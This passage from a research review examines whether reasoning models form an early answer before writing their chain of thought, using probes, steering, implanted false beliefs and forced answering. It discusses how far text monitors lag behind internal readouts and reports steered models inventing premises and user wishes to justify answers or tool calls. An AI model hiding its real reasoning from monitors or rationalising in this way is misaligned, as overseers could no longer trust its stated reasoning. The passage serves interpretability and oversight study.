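A false belief about the word lengthened the reasoning by 28%, and a true one shortened it by 31%. With 500 words in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that a belief about the answer affects how much a model reasons, because the word stays the same and the prompt intact. Such a belief can also affect the final answer, since accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points with the false belief and rose by about 10 with the true one.

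The false statements lengthened some solutions much more than others. The standard deviation of solution length rose from 147 to 478 tokens, which suggests that a minority of very long solutions accounts for much of the increase in length.

An implanted belief may not behave like a natural first guess, though. Fifty repetitions teach the model a specific fact, which it can later recall at any point in its reasoning. A natural guess may be vague, or may form only when the model must answer immediately. The experiment shows what a strong wrong belief can do, but not how often an ordinary guess is strong enough to have the same effect. A useful follow-up would measure direct answers after the training and check whether small shifts in them produce small changes in length.

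The comparison groups also cast doubt on the claim that the high- and low-deviation words were equally difficult. After training on unrelated statements, the model got 89.5% of low-deviation words right but 67.0% of high-deviation ones. The high-deviation words were probably harder to count. Wrong guesses that the model adopted as final answers cannot easily explain the gap, because a final answer that matches the guess has a low deviation.

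Steering a model's activations is another way to interfere with an early choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models have already decided to call an outside tool when they start to reason. Steering along the direction that represented this decision made the models deliberate for longer. This effect resembles that of a false belief, and steering requires no new training, but deciding whether to use a tool differs from guessing a numerical answer.

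### How a guess might reach the later reasoning

Dang and colleagues suggest that the guess returns through attention to the question. For each token, they divide the attention weight on each earlier token by the weight an even split would give. At the 400th token, an even share would be about 1/400, or 0.0025, so a question token that receives 0.01 scores 4.

In layers 21 to 30 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attention to the question was usually low but more than quadrupled when the model began a reflection. Attention to earlier counts also rose, but less sharply. When the model wrote "Wait" in the strawberry example, it attended more to the question and to its own early, hesitant remarks, and less to the passage where it had counted the letters.

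This attention pattern shows where information may have come from, but not what it was. A model that was checking its work properly would also go back to the question. To link the attention to the guess, researchers would need to show that the attention heads involved carry the guessed value and that removing it makes reflection less likely.

A probing experiment gives some support for the idea that the model's activations contain a first guess that could carry over into its reasoning. The researchers averaged the activations over the question tokens at layer 24 and trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict how the model's direct answers were distributed over the numbers 1 to 5. The probe's top prediction matched the most common direct answer for 85% of 200 test words. A similar probe, using activations from just before the model started a reflection, was right more than 72%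 of the time.

The first result is not very surprising, because a direct answer depends on the question and a short fixed template, so the activations over the question must contain enough information to produce it. The probe shows that this information is fairly easy to extract, but not that the model has already turned it into a guess. A two-layer probe may learn to predict the guess from the letters in the word. Random labels like those Hewitt and Liang used would help measure how much the probe could learn by itself.

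The result at the reflection points is also harder to interpret because the activations by then reflect the model's counting as well as the question. If words for which the model's direct answer is 4 also tend to contain more of the letter being counted, a probe could predict the guess from the count. Dang and colleagues also found with the logit lens that number words close to the direct answer were more prominent than average inside the model during reasoning, but the count could explain this too. Testing words with the same true count but different direct answers would separate the effect of the guess from that of the count.

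Their forced-answering test gave a different result for how long the guess lasts. They took 100 words for which the model's most common direct answer was 2 but its final answer was 3, which was correct, and made it answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the preference for 2 was no longer detectable after one step, in which the model spelled out the word. The preference faded gradually only for a subset of words with an especially strong bias.

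Dang and colleagues argue that the guess still affects the model after it disappears from this measurement. This is possible because a model can be ready to answer 3 and still contain a signal that something is wrong. But in the average case, the evidence for that signal is indirect.

### Can methods that shorten reasoning remove the effect?

If disagreement with a first guess causes overthinking, a method that fixes the cause should shorten reasoning overall and narrow the gap between high- and low-deviation questions. Dang and colleagues tested four existing methods on 1,000 Chinese CharCount questions. Two train the model on solutions that stop soon after the first correct answer. One of these has the model imitate those solutions, and the other teaches it to prefer them to its original ones. A third method steers activations away from reflection. The fourth uses a probe to stop the model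 when its current answer is probably right.

They also built a method of their own, which stops the reasoning when attention to the question becomes unusually high.

| Method | Correct | Length, low deviation | Length, high deviation | Gap in tokens | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 935 | 1,229 | 294 | 31.5% |
| Preference for short solutions | 76.7% | 555 | 813 | 258 | 46.3% |
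| Imitation of short solutions | 78.9% | 451 | 572 | 121 | 26.7% |
| Steering away from reflection | 77.4% | 581 | 805 | 224 | 38.5% |
| Stopping with a probe | 73.1% | 703 | 913 | 210 | 29.9% |
| Removing the question | 72.9% | 727 | 838 | 111 | 15.2% |
| Stopping on attention to the question | 72.9% | 472 | 517 | 45 | 9.4% |

Dang and colleagues conclude from the percentages that existing methods shorten the reasoning but leave the influence of the guess almost unchanged, or even increase it. The gap in tokens suggests a milder conclusion, because every method reduced it. Imitating short solutions reduced it by 59%, nearly as much as removing the question did. The percentages remain high partly because the low-deviation solutions also became shorter.

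Which measure is better depends on how a guess affects reasoning. The gap in tokens is better if a conflict typically triggers a few extra checks, and the percentage is better if it multiplies the length of whatever the model would have written. The proposed mechanism doesn't establish which of these effects occurs.

Imitation also worked less well on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it reduced the percentage gap from 43.1% to 34.9%, but accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.0%, so some of the reflection it removed must have been useful. The attention-based method had the smallest gap on CharCount, but the researchers call it very preliminary, and they had to choose a suitable layer and threshold.

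### Overthinking without a wrong guess

A model can also overthink when nothing contradicts its answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested four reasoning models on school and competition mathematics. For each correct solution, they made the model answer after every step and found the earliest step at which its answer was right. If the model can first answer correctly after step 4 of a 20-step solution, the remaining 16 steps, or 80%, are redundant by this measure.

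Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking could answer correctly after the opening step in more than half of their correct solutions, yet these models wrote 16 to 62 steps on average. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also found that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. A wrong first guess seems unlikely to explain most of this extra reasoning, since the correct answer was so often available almost immediately. However, the opening step may already have corrected a wrong guess, so an answer given after it is not quite a direct answer.

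Zhai and colleagues attribute overthinking to the way developers train these models. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, extra checking is never penalized and might catch a mistake. They prove that under such a reward no finite expected stopping point is optimal. They propose subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each additional step.

This explanation is compatible with the one based on first guesses. The reward could explain why models check so much in general, and disagreement with a first guess could explain why they check some answers more than others. But the reward could also explain that variation without a first guess, because checking increases the expected reward more when a model is unsure. The experiment with implanted beliefs is hard to explain unless the model's belief about the answer plays some role, although a false belief may simply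 make the model less sure of its count.

An early estimate can affect the length of reasoning for other reasons too. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models estimation questions in which a number on one side of a threshold would be bad by the model's own values. In most models, longer reasoning went with less biased answers. The study suggests that an initial estimate on the bad side may lead to both, so the correlation may not mean that reasoning reduces bias. The model would then be reasoning longer because the estimate is unwelcome, even if it doesn't conflict with anything the model has worked out.

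### When the guess survives the reasoning

In the examples that Dang and colleagues emphasise, the model's reasoning overturns its first guess, and the harm is wasted computation. The guess could also survive the reasoning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared direct answers with answers after full reasoning and found that when the direct answer was wrong, models often repeated it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that written reasoning was more likely to support the model's original prediction when that prediction was strong.

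The deviation measure can barely detect these cases. If a model guesses 2, reasons and answers 2, the deviation is zero, so the solution is grouped with those supposedly little influenced by the guess. A study of length alone can therefore miss the most harmful cases. However, a wrong guess that persists through reasoning does not prove that the guess influenced the final answer, because the same misunderstanding of the question can produce the same wrong answer with and without reasoning.

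*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simple model of how a guess might persist. The language model first draws a hypothesis h₀ from the answers it considers likely given the question q. It then writes each token of its reasoning R with a probability that depends on that hypothesis:

probability of the next token = P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

The model is more likely to generate tokens that fit the hypothesis than tokens that contradict it, so its reasoning tends to confirm the hypothesis. Such reasoning would conflict less openly with the guess than DeepSeek-R1's did on "strawberry", where it contradicted the guess within a few lines.

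The formula is an idealisation that doesn't literally describe how a standard language model works. Random choice enters only when a token is picked, so before the first token of reasoning, the activations over a given question are the same on every run, apart from small numerical differences. They can encode a preference for several answers, such as 75% for 2 and 25% for 3, but the model can't settle on 2 in one run and 3 in another until the text itself differs.

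### From an addition circuit to a lasting guess

Dang and colleagues cite the approximate pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku as mechanistic evidence for first guesses. But that pathway computes a rough value within one forward pass, so it is only indirect evidence that a first guess can disturb thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Haiku computes its estimate when it is about to output the sum. At the end of a question, a reasoning model is about to write something like "Okay, so I need to figure out". An estimate would not help it write those words, so the approximate pathway may not be active at that point. Haiku's estimate also helps produce the right answer, whereas the proposed bias competes with the right answer.

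The tasks also differ, and nobody has shown that the mechanism for adding two numbers also estimates the number of Rs in a word or the answer to an AIME question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it remembered "strawberry" having two Rs, which sounds more like a mistaken fact than a calculation, although a model's description of its own computation can be wrong. Dang and colleagues interpret the experiment with implanted statements as a sign that incorrect knowledge is one source of the bias. Recalling a stored fact is a different mechanism from approximate addition, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

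An estimate stored at the question's tokens can remain available for thousands of tokens, because later tokens can still attend to it. It is harder to explain how the model uses the estimate. Some later component would have to retrieve it, compare it with the worked answer, and make "Wait" more likely if they differ. The model could instead make a new guess each time it returns to the question, or use an earlier remark such as "I thought it was two".

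An experiment on 17 × 24 could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would look for a direction in a reasoning model's activations that represents the rough size of the product, and steer it at the end of the question from "about 400" to "about 600". They would check that the model could still read 17 and 24 correctly. They would then supply the same working with and without steering, ending in 408 and never mentioning an estimate, and measure the probability that the next word is "Wait". If the model compares its answer with the stored estimate, steering should raise that probability. Blocking later tokens from attending to the estimate, while leaving the rest of the question visible, should remove the increase.

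Steering might also cause hesitation just by disrupting the model. To rule this out, the researchers could change the end of the supplied working from 408 to 608. The original estimate of "about 400" should then make the model more likely to write "Wait", and steering the estimate to "about 600" should make "Wait" less likely, even though 608 is wrong.

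## Decoding and steering the answer before reasoning is written

The length of a model's reasoning is only indirect evidence that a first guess affects it. A more direct test is to find the early answer in the model's activations, steer them toward the opposite answer, and read what the model then writes. Two 2026 studies came close to this test. Cox and colleagues studied answers to yes-or-no questions, and Esakkiraja and colleagues studied decisions about whether to use a software tool.

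### Reading an answer at the colon

Cox and colleagues used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to reason at length before answering. The models answered four kinds of question:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence mix up historical periods, such as one in which somebody uses an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima?
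- Social judgments: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- Sports: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- Logical deduction: does a statement fit a set of clues about the order of three objects?

Every prompt gave four worked examples. The researchers recorded the activations at the colon that ends the prompt, then let the model reason and answer. After 500 questions, they sorted the recordings by the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

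w = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

This is a difference-of-means probe. It consists of nothing but the two averages, so it has little room to learn the task by itself. For a new question with activations x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

score = (x · w) / (length of x × length of w)

In the two-number example, suppose the activations average (4, 2) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no". Then w is (3, 0). A new question at (2, 2) scores 0.71 and one at (1, 4) scores 0.24, so the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the first. The researchers shuffled which option, (A) or (B), meant "yes", so w could not just represent the choice of letter.

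The table averages the results over the five models. The AUCs come from 500 further questions per task.

| Task | Accuracy gained from written reasoning | Average AUC | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgments | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 |

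The researchers picked the best layer for each probe using the same test questions, which makes the AUCs slightly too high.

### Why the probe does worse on logic

Cox and colleagues emphasise that the probe does worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most. If a model has to write out the steps to solve a puzzle, there should be no reliable answer for the probe to find at the colon. An AUC of 0.99 on such puzzles would have suggested that the probe was detecting something other than an answer the model had already reached.

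The pattern is inconsistent. Written reasoning helps almost as much on sports as on logic, yet the early answer is much easier to read on sports. Within logical deduction, the pattern even reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from written reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model's answers may have been partly erratic, in which case nothing at the colon could have predicted them well.

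The probe seems to track the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong, and not just whether the question contains an anachronism. Detecting anachronisms could by itself produce high scores, because an anachronism often depends on one word, such as "iPhone", which the activations could reflect before the model has settled on an answer. But after reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A perfect detector of real anachronisms would have an AUC of only about 0.67 here, if the questions and the mistakes were split evenly between yes and no.

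Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar pattern without training a probe. They told Gemma-3-4B to think step by step about questions such as which city is the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. They then used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to check whether the final answer was the top-ranked word at any layer and token before the reasoning. For this question, "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia".

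| Type of question | Answer on top before reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recall of one fact | 89–92% |
| Several deductions or updates in a row | 53–63% |
| Two linked facts | 39–43% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time, except on the ordering puzzles, where the rate was 16–20%. Applying the lenses to so many layers and tokens gives the right word many chances to appear, but the wrong answers had the same chances. Zahedi and colleagues did not test whether the model used these early answers.

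### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with "..." and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

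The researchers take this as evidence that the answer forms before the reasoning. The result more directly shows that the models can give the same answers without the reasoning, which is a different claim. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers, although the probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69. The model may have worked out the answer only when it had to give one, or it may have held the answer at the colon in a form the probe didn't detect.

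Misleading reasoning had a much larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 edited each model's own reasoning as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, these edits overturned 52% to 78% of the answers, even though the probe had been nearly perfect on that task. Written reasoning can therefore change an answer even when a probe can decode that answer early. The edits overturned 16% to 54% of answers on sports, 18% to 40% on logic and 10% to 38% on social judgments.

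### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered along it while the model was writing. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed "yes" answers towards "no", and vice versa, at strengths from 2 to 20, so every flipped answer was a new mistake.

For every model and task, pushing along w flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions orthogonal to w. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes had little effect on them. In the smaller models, random pushes often brought the flip rate close to 50%, the level of guessing. The questions used for the random pushes included some the model had originally got wrong. Those answers may be easier to flip, so the comparison could understate the effect of w.

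Cox and colleagues think the direction w represents a general concept, such as "implausible", that determines the answer to a particular question, rather than "my answer is A". When they applied the logit lens to w, the top words for anachronisms included "impossible". For Gemma 2 2B, however, many of the top tokens were fragments with no obvious connection to the task, such as "awtextra" and "fortawesome".

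### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

In one sports question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. When the researchers steered it towards "yes" at strength 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise that supports the wrong answer. In another case, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was given the information that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. Under steering, it wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and agreed that Ada had come first.

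Non-entailment is a different failure, in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B had to judge the statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, after reading that they were. Under steering, it correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest, then called the statement implausible.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped replies. It used a third label, hallucination, for replies with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 54% as hallucination, 24% as confabulation and 20% as non-entailment. It labelled the remaining few as sound, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. When it classified the same replies again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

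Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against the idea that steering simply damages the model, because choosing a false premise that fits the answer takes intact reasoning. This is convincing for the Messi reply, but confabulations made up only about a quarter of the sample. General damage could explain many of the hallucinations, which became more common as the steering got stronger. One steered reply contained the invented word "choyevness".

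### What the steering changed

These experiments do not show that an early answer produced the reasoning, because the researchers did not change the activations at the colon, where they had found the early answer. They steered only the activations after the prompt, along a direction they had learned from those at the colon.

Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have directly affected the choice between "yes" and "no". That would explain the reply about limes. In the Messi reply, steering may have changed the answer through the written reasoning, in which case the false premise helped cause the wrong answer rather than merely justifying it. Once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, "plausible" is a reasonable conclusion, and the results with misleading reasoning show that these models often follow a false premise.

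Cox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar test, in which steering with directions for emotions such as fear and sadness changed how reasoning models made choices about risk. Steering only the reasoning, and not the final answer, did not reliably reduce this effect. Steering can therefore act through the reasoning, but these directions represent emotions rather than answers, and fear could affect a discussion of risk in many ways.

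An even stricter test would be to steer the model only at the colon, and not while it writes. If the answer still flipped, the change must have come from the model's internal state before it started writing.

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and got much weaker results. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text and depend less on any answer formed beforehand, because reinforcement learning has made the text useful for getting answers right.

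The method may also suit this model poorly. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought its design needed a different technique. The low flip rates are therefore weak evidence that early answers have no effect in reasoning models.

### Deciding to call a tool

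A tool is a function that software makes available to the model, such as one that sets a speaker's volume. Given a request and a list of tools, the model has to decide whether to call one or reply in words. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of test requests, When2Call and BFCL.

A simple probe applied just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The decision became harder to predict early in the reasoning, but was almost perfectly predictable by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

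The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call by shifting their activations along the difference between the averages for the two decisions. They report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test set. The table gives the flip rates at the strongest steering they tried for each combination, with 100 requests in each direction.

| Model | Test set | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
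|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

The same steering flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions, 18% to 29%, when its reasoning was turned off. The written reasoning may have amplified the effect, although a longer reply also contains more tokens to steer.

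In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, considered what the user might want, and set the volume to 100.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered replies with the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the replies in which steering had produced a tool call. Of these, 53 invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. The other five mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason.

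When the push was instead away from a tool call, 18 of the 27 flips on which the judges agreed mainly involved longer hesitation, and none involved invented support. For instance, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model's reasoning dwelt on whether it also needed the name of the state, and the model then asked for more details. The judges knew which reply came from the steered model and which way the researchers had pushed it, so they may have been too ready to see rationalisation.

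Unlike Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the activations over the request itself, so they interfered with the early decision. But they kept steering through the reasoning and the final choice, so their results show that the direction affects the decision but not how much of the effect comes from the state before the reasoning.

### How choosing an action differs from solving a problem

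A model can properly decide to call a tool before doing any reasoning, so finding that decision early is not evidence that the model also has an early answer to the problem. Given 17 × 24, the model only needs to recognise a multiplication and see that a calculator is available to decide whether to use it. That decision contains no information about the product, 408, whereas an early estimate of "about 400" is a claim about the product that the working can confirm or correct.

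The standard for a good decision also differs. Mendi and Bent (2026) point out in *Why2Speak* that doing nothing can be the right action, and that wrongly acting can be more or less harmful than wrongly doing nothing. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given point in a group conversation. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a classifier that used only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

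The probe alone does not explain the low early figure. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, and a probe at the same position predicted that version's decisions with an AUC of 0.997. Without reasoning, the original model spoke up on 99% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent, so it apparently had no useful early decision for the reasoning to justify.

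Refusing a request looks more like calling a tool. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave harmful and harmless requests to four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B. A probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The signal was weak over most of the request and rose sharply near its end. For 70% to 97% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of request, turning reasoning on did not change whether the model usually refused.

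Ri and colleagues checked that the first word of the reasoning did not reveal the outcome. This control is weaker than Mendi and Bent's, because the wording of the request could still reveal it. Even so, models could plausibly decide quickly whether to refuse, because developers train refusal into them very heavily. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, but its early decision was readable in only one. How early a decision forms therefore depends on the decision as well as the model.

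An early signal can also reflect outside influence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured option A. Using activations from before any reasoning was written, their probes predicted whether a model would switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the complete reasoning. They tested three models, including Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The probes detected whether a model would follow a hint, which is easier to detect than the solution to a problem.

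### Early answers in reasoning models

How early a reasoning model's answer can be decoded again depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to general knowledge questions from the MMLU test well above chance before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, compared 12 tasks using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Their probe predicted the answer no better than chance at the start of the reasoning, and became reliable only around the end of the count. But on common-sense and general-knowledge questions, it found a rough signal of the answer almost immediately.

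Xu and colleagues used that signal to cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short. Whenever the probe was confident, they stopped the model after a few tokens and made it answer. This happened on 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the digit-counting ones. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn that probes can pick up a word the model is about to write instead of a decision. They also report two tests in which a probe failed to find an early answer. In the first, Qwen3.5-4B solved almost 99% of a set of artificial logic puzzles by writing out its reasoning. Before the reasoning, a probe identified its answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing. In the second, on MMLU, the probe scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

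To check that the MMLU probe could work, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the activations. The probe recovered the answer 88% of the time even when they weakened the signal to a tenth of its full strength. Their result still does not contradict that of Boppana and colleagues, because a natural answer signal might have a different form and DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the models Han and colleagues tested.

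On almost all of the tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, their probe's best prediction from the start of the reasoning was correct less often than the answer the same model gave when it had to reply with no written reasoning. The probe may have missed some of the information in the model. But the model may also do extra computation when it has to answer at once that it doesn't do when it is about to reason. In that case, direct answers like those that Dang and colleagues collected would overstate how much of an answer a model already has when it starts to write.

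## When an answer settles during reasoning, and what a readout proves

If a model doesn't have its answer when it starts to write, the answer must form as it writes. Researchers have looked for where this happens by testing the same piece of reasoning at many places. They often find that they can read the final answer well before the model stops writing. This shows that an observer can extract the answer at that point. It doesn't show that the model has already decided, as some conclude, because the rest of the reasoning might still change the answer.

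### Three methods on the same reasoning

Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, forced answering and a monitor (Gemini reading the text) at each step of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond.

Their probe is an attention probe, which combines the activations h of all the tokens so far into a weighted average:

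pooled activations = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₜhₜ

The token weights add up to 1 and are set during training, so that the most useful tokens count most. A simple classifier then picks A, B, C or D. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning, this probe identified the model's eventual answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. An ordinary probe on single tokens was right 32% of the time, and chance was about 28%.

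As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it also scored 28%. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a probe could succeed by memorising. No probe can predict a random label for a new question, so a chance-level score doesn't show how much the probe could learn on its own. Better evidence is that the MMLU probe still scored 68% on GPQA-Diamond without further training. A probe that had only learned facts about MMLU questions should have failed there.

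### How much earlier than the text?

On MMLU, the monitor started far behind the probe and forced answering, while on GPQA-Diamond all three improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference with a performativity rate, which compares how fast two methods improve as the reasoning goes on:

performativity rate = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy |

Suppose that over the whole reasoning, the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the monitor's from 10% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, so the rate is 0.70. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the rate is zero.

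| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 means that the text and the activations revealed the answer at about the same pace. The activations could still have revealed it earlier, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also produce a rate of zero.

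The monitor's instructions also affect the rate. Gemini was told not to solve the question itself and to make no prediction until the text leaned towards an option. On an easy question, a knowledgeable reader could guess the model's answer before seeing any reasoning, but this monitor was not allowed to. Part of the gap on MMLU therefore comes from the caution these instructions required.

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

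Answers were readable earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues also tested four of the smaller R1-Distill models. In the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the answer was close to unreadable at the start of the reasoning and became clear only in the second half. The models with 7 to 32 billion parameters fell between this one and the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion and was far ahead. This is probably because larger models have memorised more of the facts MMLU tests. Early in the reasoning, the gap between probe and monitor was smaller for the small models, which made their text look less performative, but only because there was less of an answer for the probe to find.

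### Backtracking and changes of belief

DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation less often when its answer seemed settled from the start. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark these steps in 522 MMLU responses. In the 215 responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, there were 2.0 such steps per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. If models wrote "Wait" for show, they should do so as often when the answer is settled as when it isn't.

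The researchers conclude that these steps reflect real uncertainty. The data support a weaker claim, because the steps still appeared in confident responses, about half as often as in others. The model's answer is more likely to be unsettled in a response that contains self-doubt, but a single "Wait" is poor evidence either way.

The evidence on timing was even less clear. If a change inside the model leads it to write "Wait", large shifts in the probe's confidence should come just before the steps where it reconsiders. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond this relationship disappeared, and the results changed considerably with the length of the window and the cutoff for a large shift.

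### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured more precisely when an answer settles. They studied GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, closed it, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence, defined as the probability of the answer's first token.

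Each cut then falls into one of three stages, depending on a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. For 17 × 24, the stages might look like this:

- No guess: the model favours 398 with a confidence of 0.3, which is below the threshold.
- Mid-guess: it favours 418 with a confidence of 0.7, but will end with a different answer.
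- Final guess: it favours 408 with a confidence of 0.8, and 408 is the answer it will end with.

The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence. If confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.88 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. This rise is usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in all the reasoning the researchers analysed.

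Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

The mid-guesses show that reasoning before the boundary contributes to the answer. Solutions with at least one mid-guess were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens compared with 306). When GPT-OSS 20B solved the same MATH-500 problem more than once, its mid-guesses tended to repeat. For a typical pair of solutions, 71% of the distinct mid-guesses appeared in both. Something about the problem leads the model to the same wrong answers, which could be first guesses or intermediate results that every solution passes through.

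### Which solutions the boundary study left out

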